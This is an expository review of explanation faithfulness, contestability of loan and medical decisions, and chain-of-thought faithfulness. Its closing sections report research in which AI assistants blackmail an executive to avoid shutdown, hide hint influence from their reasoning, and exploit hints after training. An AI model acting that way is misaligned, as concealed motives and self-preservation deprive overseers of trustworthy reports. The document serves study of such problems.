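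Shanklin and colleagues argue that all these measures share one idea of faithfulness, but their argument is partly circular because their framework includes only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and the view that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation. Someone who holds that view has a rival idea of faithfulness, and knowing the purpose of a denial notice wouldn't necessarily change their mind.

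Some disagreement is also measurement error. When Barr and colleagues shuffled explanations between the rows of their synthetic dataset, PGI scores did not steadily worsen, which is hard to justify for any use. Even after specifying the claim, assessors still need to check that the measure can detect a false one.

If several measures suit a bank's purpose, the bank can pick the one that makes its existing notices look best. An auditor could prevent this by requiring the bank to state the claim, the comparisons and the reference profile before it calculates any scores. The auditor should also ask how the bank aggregates the scores. Suppose "high debt" is the stated reason for 1,000 denials, and removing the debt would have reversed 900 of them. An average comprehensiveness of 0.9 is accurate for the method overall, but the other 100 applicants could pay off their debts and still be denied.

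## Do explanations help people detect or contest a wrong decision?

An explanation can be faithful even when the decision it describes is wrong. Whether it helps anyone notice the mistake depends on who receives it and what else they know. An applicant who is denied a loan usually sees one explanation, which the lender chose. An auditor may see thousands, but can't assume that the lender wants the audit to succeed. A doctor who receives a model's advice can compare it with what they know about the patient.

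### Recourse and contestation

A denied applicant can accept the decision and ask what to change before she applies again, which researchers call recourse. Or she can argue that the decision was wrong and demand its reversal, which they call contestation.

Suppose a lender uses Rule A, which denies only applicants with both high debt and a missed payment. The lender tells our applicant that it would have approved her without the missed payment. If she did miss a payment, she knows what to fix. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, she has grounds for a challenge, but only because the explanation happened to mention the wrong entry.

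Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods give people only weak grounds for contesting a decision. They distinguish four things that can be wrong, listed here from strongest to weakest grounds for a challenge.

| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender denied someone who would in fact have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from the one that the applicant's true features justify |
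| Somewhere contestability | The model would make an epistemically wrong decision about some similar applicant |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar applicant |

"Normative" refers only to the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay. An applicant can rarely prove a normative error in advance, because nobody yet knows whether she will repay. If the lender's file is accurate, an epistemic error implies the two weaker faults, but neither of them implies an epistemic error. The last fault is little reason to reverse a particular decision, because most models are wrong somewhere.

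Explanations are supposed to help by exposing behaviour that conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in a decision tree they trained on German credit data. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but a counterfactual explanation showed that it would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a better risk, so the model has evidently made a mistake, but neither explanation shows whether the mistake is the denial at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382.

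The tree's faults were also easy to find. The researchers let it grow without limit, and it classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. A model tested by a lender would presumably have fewer quirks.

A simpler example from the same paper shows why the problem is general. Each applicant has a score x between 0 and 1, equal to their true chance of repaying. The lender's model estimates that chance as 2x for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for higher scores. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5.

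| Score (true chance of repaying) | Model's estimate | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Deny | Yes |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | No |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | Deny | No |

An applicant with a score of 0.20 learns from a counterfactual explanation that a score of 0.26 would have brought approval. She objects that two people this similar should get the same decision. She is right, but the lender's mistake is approving the applicant at 0.26, so both should be rejected.

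LIME fits this model exactly on either side of 0.5, and its coefficient is −2 at both 0.60 and 0.90. Both applicants can correctly object that a higher score should help. But the decision at 0.60 is right and the one at 0.90 is a serious error, and the coefficients don't distinguish them.

An anchor could state that the model approves everyone between 0.26 and 0.74. This conflicts with the sound rule that the lender should deny anyone below 0.5, but the conflict doesn't show that approving someone at 0.55 is wrong.

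Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts establish an error nearby if the common-sense rule is correct and the explanation meets certain conditions (LIME, for instance, must fit the model closely enough). If the rule is incorrect, the conflict doesn't establish an error. For example, a lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, even if their files are otherwise the same.

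### What would justify a reversal?

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that give an applicant a much stronger case. All three hold lenders to their own standards.

A lender could retrain its model with a different random seed, or with other settings it considers equally reasonable, and get a model that is about as accurate but decides some cases differently. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 30 approve an applicant while 70 deny her. If approval is the correct decision given her features, 70 models are wrong, and if denial is correct, 30 are wrong, so at least 30% of the models get her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this minimum as a lower bound on the probability that the lender's decision is epistemically wrong.

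However, the bound describes a model picked at random, before anyone knows what it decides. Once the applicant knows that the lender's model denied her, the split no longer implies a 30% chance that this denial was wrong. The split does show that the result depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, which the lender would find hard to defend if most of the equally good models approved her. Even if all 100 models denied her, the denial could still be wrong, because they could share a mistake.

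**Wrong feature values.** If the applicant proves that an entry in her file is false, the lender can correct it and run the model again. Removing a false record of a missed payment reverses the denial under Rule A, but not under Rule B, which denies anyone with either flag. A reversed result shows that the original decision was wrong only if the model is right, which a lender that relies on the model can hardly dispute.

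**Neglected evidence.** The applicant may contest a decision by pointing to relevant information that the model never received as an input. Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of challenge with a theorem that giving an ideal model more features does not, on average, increase its wrong decisions.

As stated, the theorem holds only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and every applicant has an 81% chance of repaying. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 19 in 100. New evidence then splits them into two equal groups, with chances of 79% and 83%. The lender now denies the first group and is wrong about 48 in 100 overall. But a threshold of 0.80 makes sense only if a default costs four times as much as losing a good customer. If losing a good customer costs 1, the cost of errors falls slightly, from 76 to 73.5 per 100 applicants. So the argument for considering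 all the evidence still holds if it is about the cost of errors instead of their number.

In practice, the lender has no model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that lenders tell applicants how much equally good models disagree about their case, show them their data, answer a limited number of what-if queries and accept further evidence. They say EU data-protection law arguably already gives people these rights. Training extra models and answering queries would cost money, and queries may reveal trade secrets, but the researchers reply that a right to contest a decision means little without such information.

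### Enough to start a review

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish the evidence needed to reverse a decision from the weaker evidence that may justify a review. They adopt the weaker standard, under which an explanation supports contestation if it shows a serious possibility of error. By that standard, the German applicant has a reasonable case for a review. This difference in standards accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers.

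Even so, Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations, as organisations now provide them, are a poor tool for contesting decisions. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests for low-skill service jobs. His argument depended on the claim that a better score would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness caused the low score and was irrelevant to the work, which no counterfactual about the model could establish.

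Counterfactuals that help with recourse rarely help with contestation. Advice about the future should focus on things people can change, such as work experience, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. An explanation that gives the smallest change sufficient for approval might therefore leave out the evidence an applicant needs to contest the decision. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to rely on any counterfactual that would have reversed the decision, even if it isn't the smallest.

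Testing one feature at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a black man, but would have accepted as a white man. Rule B works the same way: our applicant is still denied if either flag is cleared alone, but approved if both are. Ruling this out requires testing every combination of features, which takes three queries for two yes-or-no features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

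Many errors don't involve forbidden features. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it mentioned that ratio. Showing her the bank's record would be simpler and more reliable.

In another of their examples, a counterfactual explanation does help. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and according to the explanation, the prediction would change if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with thalassemia tend to have too much iron. If he knows enough medicine to make the connection, he can tell from the explanation that the hospital needs to know about his thalassemia.

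Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose their own what-if queries, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the relevant law. The number of queries would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private data. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar recommendation that would also give the applicant some control over which queries are run on the model, although the two papers disagree about how much an explanation can prove.

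### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

The lender's control over the explanation matters because it may prefer one that nobody can challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a lender explaining a refusal to a customer who might sue. Having several explanations to choose from is useful in a cooperative setting, but in an adversarial one the lender can choose whichever suits it best.

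It need not falsify anything to do so. Under Rule A, the Shapley shares for our applicant depend on the reference applicant as follows.

| Reference applicant | Share of high debt | Share of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither flag | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Missed payment only | 1 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, so a lender that would rather not discuss its records of missed payments could choose the last reference and attribute the whole denial to debt.

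Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that give the explainer this freedom: the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. Using one common type of model on the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. When boosted trees and logistic regression made the same decision about a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but even in those cases their SHAP explanations could differ.

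Some argue that no examiner can settle which explanation is correct, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. An examiner can reject explanations unrelated to the model, but many reasonable ones will remain.

Specific claims in an explanation can be checked. For example, "The lender would have approved her without the missed payment" is either true or false of a given model. But a lender could send an applicant one true counterfactual and leave out 99 others, and checking the one she received won't reveal what is missing.

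Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can check explanations doesn't need them. To check whether an explanation matches the model, the examiner has to query the model, and an examiner who can query it can look for discrimination or other faults directly. They advise examiners to ignore the lender's explanations and design their own tests, although they accept that nobody yet knows everything such tests can establish.

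Explanations might still help an examiner who has no idea where to look, as they helped the researchers who found "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. But the examiner should run the explanation method herself, because the lender has no reason to point out its own faults.

### Can auditors check explanations without querying the model?

Applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they have received to audit the explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this can require an enormous number of cases.

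They treat a local explanation as a region R around an applicant x and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f inside that region. The explanation's local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the two disagree:

L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ].

The auditor picks an acceptable loss γ, say 5%, and wants to know what share of all applicants received an explanation with a loss of γ or more. She has a random sample of applicants, with their decisions and explanations, and can't ask about anyone else.

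The sample size an auditor needs depends mainly on λ, the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. If a region contains one applicant in a million, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain nobody else from it, so the auditor has nothing to compare the explanation with. The theorem shows that every auditing procedure fails at least a third of the time on some model and set of explanations, unless the sample is larger than roughly 1/λ. The proof also shows that combining weak evidence from many regions does not get around this limit. A second theorem shows that a sample proportional to 1/λ is enough, with further factors that depend on γ and the accuracy required.

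The region an explanation covers can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and a straight-line rule explains a model that separates the middle sphere from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one in a billion. Real loan data aren't arranged in spheres, but the example shows how quickly regions can shrink as the number of features grows.

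The result applies much less to simple rules about a few features. If half of applicants have each flag, the anchor for our applicant under Rule A covers a quarter of applicants, so a sample of 100 would contain about 25 that it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors for small tables of data can be auditable. Their result doesn't cover SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a rule. They stress that a small local loss is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the model and still mislead.

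Query access removes most of the difficulty, because an auditor can generate applicants inside the region and submit them to the model instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample. As with an anchor, 59 matching cases in a row are good evidence that the explanation is right for nearly all of the region, however small the region is. But the auditor has to trust that the lender is answering with the model it actually uses.

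### Explanations and non-discrimination

In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* (2022), Vale, El-Sharif and Ali examine whether post-hoc explanations can meet the legal definitions in European non-discrimination law. They find the methods useful in many cases but conclude that nobody should rely on them as the only guarantee that a model's outcomes are fair.

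The lending rules illustrate one reason. Rule A doesn't use an applicant's ethnic group, so with independent sampling a SHAP chart correctly gives ethnicity a share of zero. But if 30% of one group have both flags and only 10% of another do, the rule denies the first group three times as often. The chart doesn't show this difference. A comparison of denial rates does, and it requires no explanation of any individual decision. Whether the difference is unlawful depends on how far the lender can justify the rule.

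Researchers have also shown that explanations can hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. An explanation that shows no such reliance is therefore weak evidence of fairness, particularly when it comes from the organisation under suspicion.

An explanation can be better evidence that a decision was wrong than that it was right. If changing only an applicant's recorded race reverses her denial, she has strong grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote point out that this result concerns only her, so it doesn't show that the model harms her group overall, just as equal denial rates between groups wouldn't show that the model treated her fairly.

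### Fixing the method in advance

The lender would have less freedom if it had to declare the explanation method, its settings and the reference data before seeing any applications. It then couldn't choose a different reference for each awkward case. It could still choose a flattering method at the start, so someone independent should review the declaration.

A declaration also does little good if nobody can tell whether the lender follows it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes the risk that a provider will use a biased model for its customers and show auditors an unbiased one. Publishing the model would prevent this, but lenders regard their models as trade secrets.

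Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use cryptography to address the problem. Their system combines a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof. A commitment is a published string that reveals nothing about the model's weights but can't later be matched to different weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender convince an applicant that it has carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers involved. The system works as follows:

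1. The lender commits to the model's weights before it receives any applications. It also commits to the settings for LIME or makes them public.
2. The applicant submits her data and a random number. The lender adds a random number that it committed to earlier, and the sum determines which altered copies LIME will use. Neither side can steer the sample.
3. The lender returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof that it followed the declared procedure with the committed weights.
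4. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof has to cover the model's output on every altered copy, the weight of each copy and the final regression. Repeating the regression inside the proof would take a lot of computation, so Yadav and colleagues verify its solution instead. The regression minimises a certain quantity, and the lender supplies a number that is provably no larger than the minimum. If the lender's solution gives a value within ε of that number, the value is also within ε of the minimum.

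Tests of the system used three standard datasets, two of them about credit, and 300 altered copies of the input per explanation. For small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, the preferred version of LIME took about 1.2 minutes to prove and 0.11 seconds to check, and the proof was about 10 kilobytes. A variant that first finds a nearby point where the decision changes, and explains the model there, took about 4.9 minutes. These delays are tolerable for a loan decision.

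Proofs are still much slower for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one output of a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one LIME explanation would take 75 hours if it needed a separate proof for each of 300 copies. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) extended such proofs to DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, but called them still computationally intensive. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs, and the method still requires research and development.

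A valid proof shows only that the lender computed the declared explanation from the committed model. LIME may still fit the model poorly near the applicant, her file may be inaccurate, and LIME's coefficients still leave out information, such as the fact that clearing either flag would be enough under Rule A. To learn that, she needs the model's output on a file with one flag cleared. Proving this output and the original would take two proofs of inference instead of hundreds, so proofs of what-if answers look like a better use of the technology.

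Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect a model whose developer built it to produce innocent-looking explanations. They suggest adding a proof of how the lender trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The proof shows that a model came from a committed dataset and a declared training procedure, without revealing the data or the model. An auditor would still need another way to check whether the dataset was any good.

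### Do explanations help professionals notice errors?

Professionals who use a model usually want it to work well, so the explainer's motives matter less than whether these users notice the model's mistakes.

Early results were encouraging. In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

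Snow is easy to see and to recognise as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They altered training images so that models would learn a false clue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the clue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. They compared these models' explanations with those of normal models.

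When the researchers knew what to look for, feature attributions could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. They also sometimes wrongly suggested that a normal model relied on a clue. When the clue was unknown and absent from the images being explained, no method could reliably tell the faulty models from the normal ones.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a blinded study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible false clues. Some participants saw a feature attribution, some a ranking of influential training images, and some a concept-based explanation, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user specified. A control group saw only predictions.

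Without a warning, none of the explanations helped participants detect the faulty models. When participants were warned, only the concept-based explanations helped, and only for visible clues. This suggests that explanations are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one, although judging dog breeds is very different from a radiologist's work.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this result. It proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation help detect an unknown false clue, and argues that some may be effective. But a statistical difference between the explanations of faulty and normal models is useful to a professional only if she, or software she uses, can recognise it.

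The most direct test of biased advice is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with an explanation. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model, which should have exposed the bias. But when the model was biased, accuracy was only 2.3 points higher with explanations than without them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

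Other studies report that explanations improve accuracy. One of them, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that persuaded people to agree with every suggestion would have appeared very effective.

Explanations can raise overall accuracy while making people worse at catching wrong advice. Suppose a model gives correct advice on 90 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. Without explanations, doctors follow 80% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so they get 72 + 6 = 78 cases right. With explanations, they follow 90% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so they get 81 + 4 = 85 right. Accuracy rises by seven points, but the doctors now catch only four of the model's ten errors instead of six. A trial therefore needs to report separately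 how often people follow correct and incorrect advice.

Recent evidence from medical imaging is thin. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rates only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

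Another of the eight found a clear advantage for counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to look for the model to give a different answer. The researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see these images, LIME explanations or explanations from another attribution method. The counterfactual images scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust is an improvement only when the model is right. If the images raised trust in correct and incorrect predictions alike, doctors who saw them would catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

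## Can a language model's own account of a decision serve as evidence?

Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a language model that reads each application and approves or denies it. The model can also give reasons in plain English, so the lender no longer needs LIME or SHAP to explain its decisions. For our applicant, it writes "Denied: high debt combined with a missed payment." She would find this easier to follow than a bar chart, but it is evidence of why the model denied her only if the text has the right connection to whatever produced the denial.

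### Before or after the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the input and can influence the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

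A lender can also ask for a justification after the model has decided. Only this justification is post-hoc in time, so it can't have influenced the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats free-text explanations and chains of thought as different forms of explanation, each with its own limitations.

Neither a model's explanation after a decision nor its chain of thought before one has to reflect what produced the answer. When a model justifies a loan denial, it writes text that plausibly follows the loan file, the denial and the request for reasons. It could do the same if another system had made the decision. A chain of thought comes before the answer, but the model still has the loan file as input when it answers. The applicant's name could therefore affect the answer directly, or affect which arguments the model writes down, without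 ever appearing in the reasoning. The answer might also be settled before the reasoning starts, so that the reasoning has no effect on it.

Assurance therefore needs one test of whether the account mentions the factors that influenced the decision, and another of whether the reasoning itself influenced the decision.

### Does the account mention what changed the answer?

Researchers usually test the first claim by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. For example, if a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of those 30 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 40%.

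Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. After a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

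Reasoning models still described what influenced their answers more often than earlier models did. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

Young's own test covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. He asked each model 498 questions, from general exams and graduate-level science, without a hint and then with each of six hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

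Young also used a second judging method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods' results differed most for hints that involve social pressure.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
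| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the second row probably arose because the phrase search accepted any mention of the professor's belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to B has mentioned the hint without admitting its influence. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the judge defined acknowledgement. The rate also depends on the hints. Young obtained 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and gives his more explicit hints as one likely reason.

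Most customers would see only the model's final answer, where acknowledgement of the hint was much rarer. A keyword search found it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. However, the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for reasons, so some of the gap may simply be due to short answers. A lender should still keep the chain of thought, because a search of the final text alone would miss most of these acknowledgements.

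### Decisions about people

Hints about exam answers are artificial, but the same design works for loan decisions. The researcher changes only one detail of a file, such as the applicant's religion. If the decision changes but religion doesn't appear in the model's reasoning, the account omits a factor that affected the decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this test for hiring, lending and university admissions, using seven models:

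1. A language model reads 30 sample files and proposes factors that might sway decisions.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of every file, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides both versions, and a statistical test checks whether changed decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain. The threshold becomes stricter as the number of proposed factors grows.
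4. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. The researchers report a factor as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of those cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. It denied one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

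Five of the seven models favoured women in lending, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured formal writing. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic effect, so these results don't establish unlawful discrimination. The rewritten files may also differ in unintended ways, although the researchers removed 42% of the candidate factors for this reason.

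The procedure seems good at finding omissions. It found 34 of the 40 biases that Arcuschin and colleagues had instructed a model to apply secretly. It is less suited to detecting false denials. In lending decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote that an applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which the procedure counts as a mention. If the background did affect the decision, the procedure could discard the case even though the account would be false, which is worse than incomplete.

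Training a model to reason did not obviously reduce the number of unmentioned biases in lending. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a related model without this training. The large improvement that Chua and Evans found may therefore be specific to cues that openly suggest an answer.

Medical decisions have the same problem. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) uses patient notes that differ only in the patient's stated race, and reports that a model's explanation may fail to state that race influenced its output. (SAEs, or sparse autoencoders, are a tool for studying a model's internals.)

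### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

Researchers test the second claim by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this to Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes and rewording it. Young reports that the effect on answers varied substantially between tasks.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on medical exam questions, using 14 models that were mostly small or fairly old. They deleted steps from the models' reasoning, replaced decisive words and cut the reasoning short. Accuracy typically stayed the same. It also didn't fall when the models answered without writing any reasoning, so they apparently didn't need written reasoning for these questions.

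Xu and colleagues also edited the questions. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic", but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across edits to age, sex, severity and negation, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. Reasoning that leaves out an irrelevant detail isn't misleading. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%. Its accuracy was 24%, about the same as guessing among four options, and its answers often changed when the question did. The mountain sickness example is more worrying because the reasoning misstated the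 question.

When researchers edit a model's reasoning by hand, they insert text that the model probably would not have written, and the model may ignore or correct it. Its answer could then stay the same even if the original reasoning mattered.

### One transcript is one draw

Resampling avoids this weakness because the model writes the alternatives itself. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. The same loan file can therefore lead to many chains of thought, some ending in denial and others in approval. The transcript in the lender's records is only one of these possible chains, so it doesn't show how often the model would deny this applicant or how often it would give this reason.

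A claim about one sentence's influence is a claim about the distribution of outcomes from that point onwards. Suppose our applicant's transcript includes the sentence "The missed payment suggests she is unreliable." An analyst can estimate its effect as follows:

1. Keep the transcript up to and including the sentence, and let the model finish it 100 times. Suppose 80 of the continuations end in denial.
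2. Go back to just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times from there, writing a new sentence each time. Suppose 50 end in denial.
3. Subtract. The sentence raises the probability of denial by an estimated 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.

The replacement sentences may make the same point in other words, so *Thought Anchors* (2025) keeps only replacements with a different meaning. Suppose 60 of the 100 replacements repeat the point and lead to denial 80% of the time, while the other 40 lead to denial 5% of the time. The overall denial rate is still 50%, but making the point raises the probability of denial by 75 percentage points.

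When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning and the text after it is regenerated, the model may make the same point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the point stayed out of the rest of the text. They applied the method to a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

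Macar and colleagues took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, which a reader would naturally take as the motive, were the easiest to eliminate, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. The researchers call the self-preservation result a null finding about the text, since a motive could still operate inside the model without being written down.

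The researchers also inserted expressions of doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the model's reasoning, using either handwritten sentences or sentences resampled from the model itself. The handwritten insertions had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while some of the resampled ones reduced it by up to 100%. The earlier tests with handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much a model's reasoning affects its decisions.

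### How an unmentioned factor works through the reasoning

Macar and colleagues used the same approach to find out how a hint can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning. They chose 40 exam questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they took one transcript that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They cut the transcript off after each sentence in turn, pasted the text before the cut into a prompt with no hint, and had the model complete it 100 times.

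The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the transcript was pasted in, even though the hint had been removed. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

This result shows that the two claims are distinct, because the reasoning influenced the answer but omitted why it had taken that direction. An auditor looking for a false sentence might find none.

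Hiring decisions showed a similar pattern. Macar and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, identical résumés with different names. They generated 500 transcripts for each pairing of résumé and name, then grouped similar sentences to estimate their effects on the decision. Sentences that appeared more often for a Black woman than for a white man tended to make an interview more likely, although the correlation was modest (0.25). Using a separate regression, they estimated that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect.

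If such a model writes "the candidate is overqualified", that may be why it rejected him. But the explanation omits that the model might have been less likely to write that sentence if the candidate had a different name. A lender could give our applicant a reason that is accurate but incomplete in the same way.

Resampling also changes what a counterfactual claim means. If the model denies our applicant in 60 runs out of 100, the claim has to be about the probability of denial, because there is no single decision to change. The lender can say, for example, that clearing the missed payment lowers that probability from 60% to 20%. One run with the missed payment and one without can't establish this, because a model that approves half the time regardless of the missed payment will give different decisions in half of such pairs on average.

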